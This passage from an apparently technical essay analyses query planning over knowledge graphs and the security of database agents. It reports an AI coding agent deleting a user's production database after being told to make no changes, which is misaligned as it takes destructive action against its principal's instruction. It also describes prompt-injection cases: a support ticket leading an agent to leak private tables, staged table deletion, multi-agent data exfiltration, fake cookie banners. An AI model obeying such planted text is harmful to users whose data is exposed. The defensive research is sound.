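Language models complicate this a little, because Benedikt lets a plan use constants known in advance, and a model remembers many of them. It may recall that Bong made *Okja*, search for the film's identifier, and confirm the director with a permitted lookup. Each film it confirms this way belongs in the answer, but the agent can't find films it doesn't remember. Benedikt counts a question as answered only if the plan returns all the answers, so this doesn't qualify. A user, though, couldn't tell from the list that it was incomplete.

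A second lookup can make the Smith question answerable. Suppose the university also publishes a directory with the ID and last name of every employee, which anyone can download whole. Then this plan works:

```
T1 := everything in the directory
T2 := the IDs in T1 with the last name "Smith"
T3 := the faculty records for the IDs in T2
return the IDs in T3
```

The plan relies on the rule that every faculty member appears in the directory. If somebody forgot to add one, the plan would miss that person without reporting an error.

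Some questions can be answered only with a very large number of lookups. In another of Benedikt's examples, one staff directory requires a name and an ID and returns an address, while a second requires a name and an address and returns a phone number. One open list contains all the names, and another contains all the IDs. To collect every phone number in the second directory, the plan tries every name with every ID in the first, then uses the names and resulting addresses to search the second. With 1,000 names and 1,000 IDs, the first step could take a million lookups.

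Benedikt and colleagues have a general method for finding such plans, which turns the two-database argument into a proof problem. They take two copies of the database's vocabulary and add axioms stating that both copies obey the rules about the data and agree on everything the lookups can reveal. Then they ask whether a "yes" to the query in the first copy implies a "yes" in the second. A plan exists exactly when this implication holds, and an algorithm can convert a proof of it into a plan in time proportional to the proof's length. The theorem in this form covers yes-or-no questions.

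However, a search for a proof in first-order logic may run forever when no proof exists. Practical interfaces make the problem harder by capping the number of results. In *When Can We Answer Queries Using Result-Bounded Data Interfaces?* (2018), Amarilli and Benedikt studied capped interfaces under two common kinds of rules about the data. They left open whether any algorithm can always tell which questions are answerable by plans that may use all of relational algebra.

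Simpler interfaces are easier to analyse. *Equivalent Rewritings on Path Views with Binding Patterns* (2020) covers functions that take an input and follow a fixed path of relations, and questions about one relation of one known entity. For these, a regular expression describes exactly which paths a suitable plan without redundant calls can take.

These methods require a formal query, but users ask questions in ordinary language, so the methods seem most useful before deployment. A designer could write down a hundred questions the agent should be able to answer, test each against the proposed primitives, and add a primitive wherever no plan exists.

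### Ranking 10,000 nodes

Suppose a graph has 10,000 nodes and a user asks which has the most links. The agent has a primitive that lists nodes, 100 to a page, and a one-hop lookup that returns the links of a single node. It needs 100 calls to list the nodes and 10,000 to read their links. It can't skip any node, since a node it hasn't read might have more links than all the others.

| Available operation | Calls to list the nodes | Calls to rank them |
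|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one node's links | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lookup that accepts 100 nodes at once | 100 | 100 |
| Aggregate that counts and sorts on the server | 0 | 1 |

The last row could be a single SPARQL query:

```sparql
SELECT ?node (COUNT(*) AS ?links)
WHERE { ?node ?relation ?other }
GROUP BY ?node
ORDER BY DESC(?links)
LIMIT 1
```

At two seconds per call, the agent with the one-node lookup would take more than five and a half hours to check all 10,000 nodes. Making many calls in one turn would shorten the wait, but the model would still have to read all the results and keep track of the largest. Even if it handled each node correctly 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, it would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

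Just counting the nodes takes fewer calls, 100 if the agent has to page through the list and one if the server returns a total with the first page.

The database also has to read every node to answer the aggregate query, but it can do so in a fraction of a second and without miscounting. This is a good reason to include a counting primitive even in an otherwise minimal set. The experimental agent GraphWalk has trouble with counting questions, and Microsoft has added an aggregation tool to its database server for agents. A designer can keep such a tool fairly narrow by letting the agent choose only the relation to count and the number of results to return.

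### What a checker can decide

A checker might need to determine whether one query is contained in another, meaning that on every possible database, the second returns every row the first does. If the second query defines the rows a user may see, containment guarantees that the first never returns a forbidden row.

Chandra and Merlin showed in *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases* (1977) that software can always decide this for conjunctive queries. These consist of conditions joined by "and", and correspond to simple SQL queries that filter by equality and join tables. Take these two:

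```
Q1: every film f such that some person d directed "Mother",
    d directed f, and Song Kang-ho acted in f
Q2: every film f that some person directed
```

To test whether Q1 is contained in Q2, the checker builds a tiny database that contains just what Q1 requires:

```
directed(d, Mother)
directed(d, f)
acted_in(Song Kang-ho, f)
```

Here `d` and `f` are made-up constants. The checker then runs Q2 on this database. Q2 returns `f`, which proves that Q1 is contained in Q2 on every database of any size. For the other direction, the database for Q2 contains only `directed(d, f)`. Q1 returns nothing on it because it has no *Mother*, so Q2 is not contained in Q1.

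The problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. That rarely matters here because the difficulty grows with the length of the queries, which tend to be short. Comparisons such as "after 2010" make the problem harder, but it remains decidable.

Containment isn't enough to protect private data, however. "Employees who earn more than 100,000" is contained in "employees", but its answer reveals something about salaries. A checker should instead test whether the permitted tables alone are enough to answer the query, which is a version of the two-database problem.

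This guarantee no longer holds when queries can use all six operators. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of relational algebra queries, whether they always return the same rows, or whether one always returns every row the other does (containment). Both results follow from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The cause is the combination of difference with the other operators, which lets a query express conditions such as "films that no critic has reviewed". A checker can still handle many individual queries of this kind, but it will sometimes have to give up or reject a harmless one.

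This result can still apply to an interface whose primitives are all simple lookups. An agent can look up each film's reviews and keep the films for which the lookup returns nothing. Benedikt calls this a non-membership check, and it brings a form of difference back into the plan even though no primitive computes a difference.

The best-known complexity result about SPARQL concerns running a query rather than comparing two. Pérez, Arenas and Gutierrez proved in *Semantics and Complexity of SPARQL* that checking whether a candidate answer to a query is correct for a given dataset is PSPACE-complete, even without filters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and a PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

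How hard a query is to evaluate depends on which operators it uses. According to *Foundations of SPARQL Query Optimization* (2008), evaluation is NP-complete for queries built from "and", "union" and filters. It becomes PSPACE-complete for queries that combine "optional" with "and" and "union". The "optional" operator keeps a result even if part of the pattern has no match, so a list of films and their awards can include films with no awards.

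This result treats the query as part of the input, so the worst cases are long and contrived. *Foundations of Modern Query Languages for Graph Databases* (2016) reports that if the query is fixed and only the data grow, evaluating basic graph patterns, in which every part must match, takes polynomial time and only logarithmic memory. The result is no evidence that a typical query is hard to check for mistakes, but the operator of a public server should still set time limits or forbid some operators, because a stranger can submit a query that ties up the machine.

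### An agent in a loop is a program

These results undermine the claim that primitives make agents easier to verify. Each call may be trivial to check, but an agent that chooses its next call after seeing each result is in effect a program with loops and branches. A guarantee about single calls needn't hold for the whole sequence.

Calls that are each allowed can together reveal private data. Suppose a database's only salary operation returns the average for a group and, to protect individuals, rejects groups of fewer than five. An agent asks for the average salary of five people and gets 4,000. It then adds Ana to the group and gets 4,500. A checker that examines calls one at a time would approve both, but the agent can now calculate Ana's salary as 6 × 4,500 − 5 × 4,000 = 7,000.

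Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its output has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to an agent with a limited context and a maximum number of calls, which has finitely many possible runs. But there are far too many runs to examine, and nobody can currently work out from a model's weights what it will do in each.

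A single SQL query can be easier to verify than a chain of primitives because the query is complete before it runs and has a fixed meaning. If the query is conjunctive, Chandra and Merlin's test also applies directly.

Defenders of primitives can reply that a checker only has to analyse what the agent proposes or has done, not the agent itself. Suppose the agent must submit its whole plan before any call runs, without open-ended loops or choices that depend on later results. Benedikt uses "plan" in a similar sense, for a fixed sequence of steps, each of which may apply a lookup to every row of an earlier result. A plan that only looks things up, filters by equality and joins corresponds to a conjunctive query, so the checker can test it as a whole. The four film calls from earlier would be about as easy to check this way as the equivalent SPARQL.

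Requiring a complete plan in advance reduces flexibility. In Benedikt's plans, ordinary software combines the intermediate results by relational algebra. A language agent often combines them by reading, for example when it picks the right *Mother* from a list of candidates. To complete a plan in advance, the designer must either turn such choices into fixed rules or divide the task into several plans, with a new check after each choice.

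Finished logs are easier still to check, because they contain only specific calls and results. Software can run the calls again on a saved copy of the data, confirm that every identifier came from the user or an earlier result, and recompute any total in the answer. The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the log's length. The software can also detect the two averages that exposed Ana's salary if someone has written a rule about overlapping groups, though by then the agent has already seen them.

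These replies are sound, but most of them work equally well for logged SQL. Primitives make checkers simpler to write because there is no query to parse, but they don't make new kinds of guarantees possible.

### Triple Pattern Fragments

*The Rule of Least Power* (2006), written by Tim Berners-Lee and Noah Mendelsohn for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), recommends using the least powerful language suitable for the purpose. Software can easily reuse a table of temperatures published as plain data, for example, but may be able to do little with a program that draws the same temperatures on a screen. The language must still suit the task, and one-hop lookups are too weak to be suitable for ranking 10,000 nodes. The rule is design advice and doesn't specify how much power a task needs.

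Knowledge graph researchers tested a similar trade-off on the public web long before language agents used these graphs. Many organisations ran SPARQL endpoints, servers that accept any query from anyone, and many were unreliable. *brTPF* (Hartig and Buil-Aranda, 2016) cites a study that monitored over 400 endpoints for 27 months. Only 32.3% were available more than 99% of the time, and 50.4% were available less than 95% of the time, or down for at least a day and a half each month.

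*Triple Pattern Fragments* (Verborgh, Vander Sande and colleagues, 2016) proposes a much weaker interface. The server accepts only one triple pattern per request, in which the subject, relation and object can each be fixed or left open. That makes eight shapes of request, including one for every direction of lookup, so the Smith problem doesn't arise. The server returns the matching triples in pages, with an estimate of the total number of matches. Software on the user's computer breaks a SPARQL query into such requests and joins the results.

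Hartig, in *Linked Data Fragments*, illustrates this with a query for everything written by people Alice knows:

```
1. (Alice, knows, ?x)   -> Bob, Eve, Dan
2. (Bob, wrote, ?y)     -> Post91
3. (Eve, wrote, ?y)     -> nothing
4. (Dan, wrote, ?y)     -> ...
```

A SPARQL endpoint would need one request. The client could also use only two patterns by fetching every "wrote" triple in the dataset and discarding most of them, which takes fewer requests but transfers more data.

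Verborgh and colleagues compared the two designs on a synthetic dataset of 100 million triples, with one server, one cache and between 1 and 240 clients. The restricted server used much less processing power, and its performance declined less as the number of clients grew. Caching also worked much better, because different queries often needed the same fragments. But clients completed fewer queries in a given time and used more bandwidth. The researchers describe query times as slower but more stable.

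Caching works well partly because a dataset has only finitely many triple pattern fragments, so a server can even compute them in advance, as Linked Data Fragments' *In depth* explains. The number of possible SPARQL queries has no such limit.

The interface also worked on a real public dataset. Verborgh (2015), in *DBpedia's Triple Pattern Fragments*, reports on nine months of running it for DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Availability averaged 99.99%, with about 40 minutes of downtime in total, and the cache served 43.0% of the 16,776,170 requests. The load averaged less than one request per second, so this wasn't a severe test, and the comparison with other people's endpoints wasn't controlled.

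Hartig and Buil-Aranda later made the primitive slightly more powerful by letting the client attach intermediate results to a request. In the example above, the client could send `(?x, wrote, ?y)` with the three names and get all the posts in one request instead of three. The server caps the number of attached results, which limits the extra work per request. In tests with 145 queries on 10 million triples, this reduced the number of requests and the amount of data transferred without a significant loss of throughput. Designers of agent tools could do much the same by letting a lookup take a list of identifiers.

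Triple Pattern Fragments are the best precedent for a primitive interface, and they show that a weak public interface can support complex queries with less load on the server. But they are narrow in only two of the three senses, since there is one tool and each call can do little. They don't limit the client's authority over the data, because a client can leave the subject, predicate and object all open and download the entire dataset page by page.

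The clients were also ordinary programs that followed a correct algorithm for joining results, so the experiments didn't test whether a language model would plan the requests correctly. The extra requests would probably also be a bigger problem for a model, since each round of calls requires another step of reasoning as well as a short network delay. A sensible compromise would be to have the model write a plan and ordinary software execute it, so that the model doesn't have to choose every request itself.

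### What an empty result means

Even a correct plan can lead to a false conclusion if the graph is incomplete. When the lookup for Eve's posts returns nothing, the agent may conclude that Eve wrote nothing, or only that the graph has no record of any posts by her. The operation's type doesn't determine which conclusion is justified.

*Discoverable Agent Knowledge* (Payne, Tamma and Daga, 2026) proposes that publishers of knowledge graphs declare in a machine-readable profile whether their data is complete. Its example is a medical agent that checks whether two drugs are dangerous together. If the table of dangerous combinations is complete (the closed-world assumption), an empty result means that the combination is safe in this respect. Under the open-world assumption, which is usual for knowledge graphs, an empty result means only that nobody has recorded a danger. A publisher can also declare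 a single relation complete and leave the rest open.

The profile has four parts:

- **Semantic expressivity** covers the logical language of the graph's schema and how well the data conform to it.
- **Task-relative grounding** is the share of the terms in a task whose meaning the schema fixes.
- **Epistemic trust scope** covers whether anyone has checked the graph for contradictions, which inferences the server actually performs, and which relations are complete.
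- **Agentic discoverability** is the share of task types for which an agent can tell from the published description alone whether the graph is suitable.

The test for grounding resembles Benedikt's two-database argument. A term has a fixed meaning if any two interpretations of the schema that agree on the exposed terms also agree on that term.

In the worked example, a conference chair wants a list of researchers who have published on a subject but have never been invited speakers at a major conference. The task uses six terms, such as "researcher", "paper" and "invited speaker". Three graphs seem to offer the data:

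| Graph | Terms with a fixed meaning | Is the list of invited speakers declared complete? | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 6 | No | No, "invited speaker" has no definition |
| Second | 6 of 6 | No | No, a missing record proves nothing |
| Third | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes, if the declaration covers the relevant conferences |

An agent that used the second graph could run a valid plan and still put former invited speakers on the list. The same graph would be fine for listing known invited speakers, because that task doesn't require drawing conclusions from missing records. Payne and colleagues place Wikidata and DBpedia in the same category as the second graph because, without additional declarations, neither can support a reliable claim that something never happened.

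Likewise, when a lookup by date returns nothing, de Martim's legal agent may say that the provision wasn't in force only if somebody guarantees that the graph is complete for that period.

Payne and colleagues describe the proposal as a vision, and nobody can yet compute the full profile for a graph as large as Wikidata. If a declaration of completeness is wrong or out of date, the agent will draw false conclusions with more confidence than it would have without the declaration. Free-query interfaces need these declarations just as much, since a SPARQL query can return an empty result for the same reasons as a primitive.

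## Security reasons for limiting an agent's operations, and the incidents that test them

The errors described so far are unintentional, but an attacker can also cause errors by putting text where an agent will read it, such as in a support ticket or a database comment field. Defenders of primitive interfaces argue that an agent with only small, fixed operations can do little harm even when misled. This is partly true, but much of the protection comes from limits on the agent's authority, which a developer can impose on any kind of interface.

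### Least privilege, economy of mechanism and complete mediation

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing secure systems. The case for limiting agents rests mainly on these:

- **Least privilege.** Every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or an attack, and an auditor who investigates a misused privilege has fewer programs to examine.
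- **Economy of mechanism.** The protection mechanism should be as small and simple as possible. Normal use rarely reveals a flaw that lets intruders in, so people have to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line.
- **Complete mediation.** The system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits least privilege to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

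Least privilege concerns how much authority an agent has, so it doesn't favour primitives over SQL. Economy of mechanism gives primitives more support, since one person can read all the source code of a server with five lookups. But the principle applies to the guard rather than to the operations behind it, and an ordinary database's permission system can also serve as the guard. That system is large, but unlike a new tool server, it has had decades of use and testing. Complete mediation is easy to violate by accident. Replacing an agent's SQL tool with primitives achieves little if the agent also has a shell and can find the database password.

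Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend listing what a program may do instead of what it may not. Users usually notice and report a mistake in a list of permissions because it blocks something legitimate, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions can let something through for years. This is a good argument for a fixed allowlist such as the SAT-Graph API's read-only operations, though it also applies to database permissions, which are an allowlist.

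### Why parameterised queries have no equivalent for prompts

SQL injection is the older relative of prompt injection. It affects programs that build a query by pasting a visitor's text into it:

```python
# vulnerable: the visitor's text becomes part of the query
db.run("SELECT id FROM films WHERE title = '" + text + "'")

# safe: the visitor's text can only be a value
db.run("SELECT id FROM films WHERE title = :title", title=text)
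```

In the vulnerable version, a visitor can change what the query does by typing a fragment of SQL. The safe version uses a parameterised query, which the database receives separately from the visitor's text. The database fixes the query's structure before it uses the text, so it compares the whole text with the titles in the table, even if the text contains SQL.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model processes the developer's instructions and an attacker's text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or mark the untrusted passages, but these methods only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely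 fixed, and warns buyers to distrust products that promise to stop it.

The article describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in a conventional program. For a language model, David C recommends assuming that the trick will sometimes work and using ordinary software to limit the consequences. A developer should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Under a rule the article takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger shouldn't use.

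A primitive is usually a named, parameterised query, so it prevents SQL injection. But the model chooses the values after reading text that an attacker may have written. If that text causes the model to look up the wrong customer, the call will still contain a valid customer number, and the schema will accept it.

### Fixing the agent's actions before it reads the data

Even if nobody can make the model immune to prompt injection, a developer can choose the agent's actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on this idea. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

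Suppose a user asks an agent to email Ana a summary of her open support tickets. Four of the patterns would handle the request as follows:

- **Action selector.** The model picks a predefined action, such as "send Ana her open tickets", and never sees the result. Text in a ticket cannot influence a model that doesn't read it, but nobody writes a summary either.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model commits to two calls, one that reads the tickets and one that emails Ana. It can then read the tickets and write the summary, but it can't add a call. A malicious ticket can still change what the email tells her.
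- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and calls the tools but never sees the tickets. A quarantined model reads them but has no tools. The privileged model handles the summary as a variable, such as `$SUMMARY`, and ordinary software inserts the actual text when it sends the email.
- **Code, then execute.** The privileged model writes a complete program that calls the tools and the quarantined model.

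The other two patterns are map-reduce and context minimisation. In map-reduce, a separate model examines each document and may return only something harmless, such as "yes" or "no". Context minimisation removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply.

De Martim's primitive interface doesn't follow any of these patterns. It fixes the set of operations but not their sequence. The agent searches, reads the candidates, and then decides what to call next, so an attacker who could edit a description in the graph might influence that decision. Task-specific tools come closer to an action selector if the application shows the results directly to the user instead of returning them to the model.

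Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give another example of individually allowed calls causing harm together. Their desktop assistant commits in advance to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An attacker's text could still change the arguments to those commands, so that the assistant finds sensitive files and moves them to a public network drive.

Their SQL agent answers questions such as "Show the distribution of salaries in department C". It writes SQL, reads the results, runs Python to analyse and plot them, and revises its queries until it considers the answer good enough. The attacker may be the user or someone who can write to the database, and may want to steal or destroy data, run code on the server or overload it. The case study considers several ways to protect it:

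| Design | What it protects | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code processes the query results, and no model reads them | Text in the database can't influence a model | The agent can't judge whether the data answers the question, so it can't improve its query |
| A sandbox for the Python code | The production system and outside servers | Data can still leak through the analysis and the plots |
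| A person approves each step | Potentially everything | The number of requests grows with every question, iteration and query |
| Software that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe | Whatever the classifier recognises | False alarms, extra computing and attacks designed to fool the classifier |

Withholding query results from the agent is the most secure of these options, but it also reduces the agent's usefulness the most, since that usefulness comes largely from being able to look at a result and try again. The sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but it leaves the data itself exposed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a sandbox less necessary for SQL than for Python, since SQL is more specialised and the database has its own access rights. Their analysis therefore treats SQL as a fairly weak tool and the database as the natural place to limit what it can reach.

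### CaMeL and the tasks it loses

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. For the request about Ana's tickets, the privileged model might write this program:

```python
tickets = get_tickets(customer="C-104", status="open")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these tickets", tickets)
send_email(to="ana@example.com", body=summary)
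```

An interpreter runs the program in a restricted form of Python. A malicious ticket may spoil the summary, but it can't add a fourth line to the program. The interpreter also labels every value with its source and who may read it, and passes these labels on to any value computed from it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the developer's policies. For example, a policy might allow `send_email` only if the recipient may read everything that went into the body. Another policy could reject the call if the program took the address from the text of a ticket, which is an untrusted source.

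CaMeL's security comes from controlling which data may influence which action, not from weakening the agent's operations. Its privileged model can write loops and branches, so it can express more than an agent that makes one call at a time. Small typed tools also help, because a policy about recipients is easy to write when `send_email` has an argument called `to`. Documented outputs help as well. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of each tool's output to their benchmarks, because the privileged model must write code to process results it has never seen. An interface like de Martim's, with a defined type for every result, would provide this from the start.

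Agents complete far fewer tasks with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave teams of agents 112 industrial maintenance tasks, once with CaMeL on every agent and once without it. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had turned off the security policies, so the drop comes from planning in advance and keeping data away from the planner.

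Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes an agent discovers that it needs another call only after seeing a result, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in the program. In other runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The program then continued with the wrong data, a silent error that a security measure had made more likely.

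The policies also reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halved that number in the banking part of AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which each propose a competing defence, report similar losses. With one of the agents tested in *Kairos*, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 28.3% to 0.4%, but completed ordinary tasks fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. In *SecureClaw*, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

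*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance more favourably, as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Developers of rival systems have some incentive to report that CaMeL performs worse, and SecureClaw's comparison needed an adapter to run it. But Ilia Shumailov, who helped write the original CaMeL paper, also helped write *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which reports a large loss too. The loss is probably real, though smaller for stronger models.

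CaMeL's protection has gaps too. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Malicious text in the database had no effect on the agent that read it or on the agent that coordinated the work. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which treated them as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address, even though every agent had behaved as designed. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents as separate arguments. In 949 attacked runs per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

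Those averages combine very different results across models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1 but never against an undefended GPT-5.5. However, the benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested, so better models may still need such defences.

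Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks in CaMeL. Its labels can miss information that a program reveals by not taking a branch, and because CaMeL retries failed programs, an attacker could gradually learn a secret from which attempts the policies block. Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that, roughly, changing the protected inputs can't change the probabilities of what an observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Their agent, Randori, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof guarantees that the interpreter enforces the labels, but a developer can still mislabel data or permit an exception that an attacker can use.

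Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), does some of the checking before any tool runs. It translates CaMeL's program into a finite-state model and tests it against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and can try to repair the plan.

Fixing the plan in advance is also less effective if the attacker can influence which of its branches the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A plan for such an agent may include a step for dismissing cookie banners, which an attacker could trigger with a fake one. The researchers added checks, but these did not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without blocking legitimate pages.

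### What database servers are allowed to do

These defences depend on someone having thought about which tools the agent needs, but many developers of public database servers for agents seem not to have done so. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases. They sorted the operations in each server's code into reading, writing and administration, and compared them with the access that users were told to grant in its instructions.

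For 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher class of access than the code appeared to use. Forty-seven explicitly called for full administrative rights, although 31 of these contained only commands that read or insert rows. One recommended a superuser account to read three tables of metadata. Forty-six servers, possibly including some of these, had working passwords or connection details in their published code. The access comparison leaves out queries that a server receives only at runtime, so it may overstate the excess for servers whose tool accepts any SQL the model writes, though an analytics agent still doesn't need permission to delete tables.

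Ma and colleagues staged an attack to show the consequences. A server meant only for reports had an administrator's credential, and malicious text in the agent's context led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database recorded an ordinary command from an authorised account and had no information showing that the server was supposed only to read data.

Their remedy, also called MAP, runs in the operating system's kernel, outside both the server and the database. A developer assigns each server process a ceiling, and MAP applies this rule:

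```
READONLY < WRITE < ADMIN
allow the query if class(query) <= ceiling(process)
```

MAP determines the class from the first keyword of the query. `SELECT` counts as reading, `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` as writing, and commands that change the database's structure as administration. A query that begins with anything else also counts as administration, following Saltzer and Schroeder's advice about safe defaults. When the researchers repeated the attack with a `READONLY` ceiling, the report still worked, and the deletion failed before it reached the database.

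Classifying statements by their first keyword is crude. Some legitimate reads begin with `WITH` instead of `SELECT`, so a read-only server can't run them. A `SELECT` can also call a stored function that changes data, and checking the first keyword doesn't detect this. MAP also lets through any message in a format it doesn't support, so its mediation is complete only for supported formats.

Of the 254 servers, 123 worked well enough to test, and all 123 continued to run the legitimate operations that the researchers tried. MAP added an average of 28 microseconds to a query and reduced the median number of queries per second by 13.6%. Query time at the 99th percentile rose by about 40%.

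MAP restricts only what a process may do with the tools and the SQL, not the choice of tools or the SQL itself. A separate database account with minimal rights for each server would have stopped the same attack, and Ma and colleagues call this "a strong baseline". They add MAP because in practice several servers often share one account.

### Which limit would have helped

Two well-known cases from 2025 also involved agents with access to databases. In the first, security researchers showed how data could leak through the MCP server of Supabase, a database hosting company. A support ticket contained instructions addressed to an AI agent. When a developer asked a coding agent to look at the tickets, the agent copied private data from another table into a reply that the ticket's author could read. The agent's credential bypassed the database's row-level security, the rules on which rows each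 account may see.

Weaker tools would have prevented this, because an agent that could only fetch a ticket and add a reply could not have reached the private table. Giving the agent less authority, through an account with access only to the tickets, would have worked equally well. A read-only account would have blocked the reply, but the agent could still have read the private data and shown it to the developer. Having fewer tools would not have helped, since one SQL tool was enough to read the private table and write the reply.

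The other case involved no attacker. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was using it to build an application and had told it not to make any changes. Nothing enforced that instruction, because it was only text in the model's context. Replit later announced that it would separate development databases from production ones. This limits the agent's authority, which suits the job better than giving it weak tools, because an agent that builds applications has to be able to change and delete tables somewhere.

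The staged attack on the job applicants' data differs because its tools were already fairly narrow. One agent could query a database and another could send messages. The harm came from sending the right data to the wrong person, so the useful limit would have been a list of permitted recipients.

Single cases can't show how much each limit helps in general, because nobody repeated the same events with a different one. Benchmarks allow a fairer comparison. *The Same Zero* (2026) tests AgentDojo's tool filter, which has the model choose the tools it needs for a task and then disables the rest. It uses the banking tasks with DeepSeek's chat model. *Kairos* compares CaMeL with Progent, a system of programmable rules about what an agent may do with its tools, on all four parts of AgentDojo. Both measure how many tasks the agent still completes while under attack:

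| Source | Defence | What it limits | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Same Zero* | None | | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| *The Same Zero* | Tool filter | Number of tools | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| *Kairos* | None | | 28.3% | 72.0% |
| *Kairos* | Progent | Authority over each call | 5.4% | 70.2% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | Influence of untrusted data | 0.4% | 37.0% |

The models and tasks differ, so only rows from the same source are comparable. Removing tools stopped every attack, but the agent could no longer do most of its work. Rules about authority stopped about four in five attacks and reduced the agent's work very little. *SecureClaw* also found that Progent completed twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL, 59 compared with 29. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which limits the authority that one agent passes to another, reports a moderate drop in task completion of 8.6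 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

None of these tests includes a primitive interface for reading a database. But AgentDojo's tools, which send emails, make payments and book hotels, are already small typed operations, so the undefended agents in the table were using something close to a primitive interface. Many of the attacks on them still succeeded. This is fairly strong evidence that typed operations alone don't protect an agent, at least when some of those operations can change things.

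### What authority limits can and can't replace

Read-only roles, views and sandboxes therefore give a developer much of the security of a primitive interface while letting the agent write SQL. Row-level security adds limits for each user. In PostgreSQL, a rule that lets customers see only their own tickets might look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets
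  FOR SELECT USING (customer = current_user);
```

If the agent connects with Ana's account, the database applies this condition to every query on the table. `SELECT * FROM tickets` returns only Ana's tickets, even if the model wrote the query badly or someone persuaded the model to send it. The condition also covers queries that nobody foresaw, which a review of individual tools can't do.

But these measures work only if they are configured correctly, and primitives can make configuration mistakes less serious. Many applications use one database account for all customers and store the current customer's number in a session setting. If the access rule relies on that setting, an agent that can write any SQL may be able to change it. An agent can't do this through a server that offers only `get_tickets()`. Primitives can also limit the rows and resources used by each call, and they put the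 customer, recipient or amount in a named argument that a policy can check.

Even with named arguments, a defence can miss fields it should check. *The Same Zero* proposes a defence that checks who a call is aimed at by looking at fields with names such as `recipient`, `to` and `email`. Its list didn't include `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`, which AgentDojo's email tool uses. All three attacks that succeeded against this defence used another small operation, `update_password`. An agent that is allowed to change a password can change it to the wrong one, and making the operation smaller wouldn't prevent that.

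### How a read-only primitive leaks data

A primitive that can only read can still reveal more than the user may see. Suppose a company gives its customer service agent this tool:

```
get_ticket(ticketId: int) -> Ticket
```

The operation has one typed argument, returns one record and can't write. But the server uses an account that can read every ticket. If Ana asks about ticket 5817, which belongs to another customer, the call fits the schema and the server returns the ticket. The agent could copy the whole table by repeating the call with other numbers. The server is a confused deputy in the original sense, because it uses its own privileges to answer a request from someone who lacks them.

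Telling the model to show Ana only her own tickets isn't reliable, because an attacker can mislead the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend enforcing the limit outside the model, so that the agent can't reach another customer's data during the session. The server can take Ana's identity from her login, which the model can't alter, and refuse any ticket that isn't hers. Adding a `customerId` argument wouldn't help if the model fills it in.

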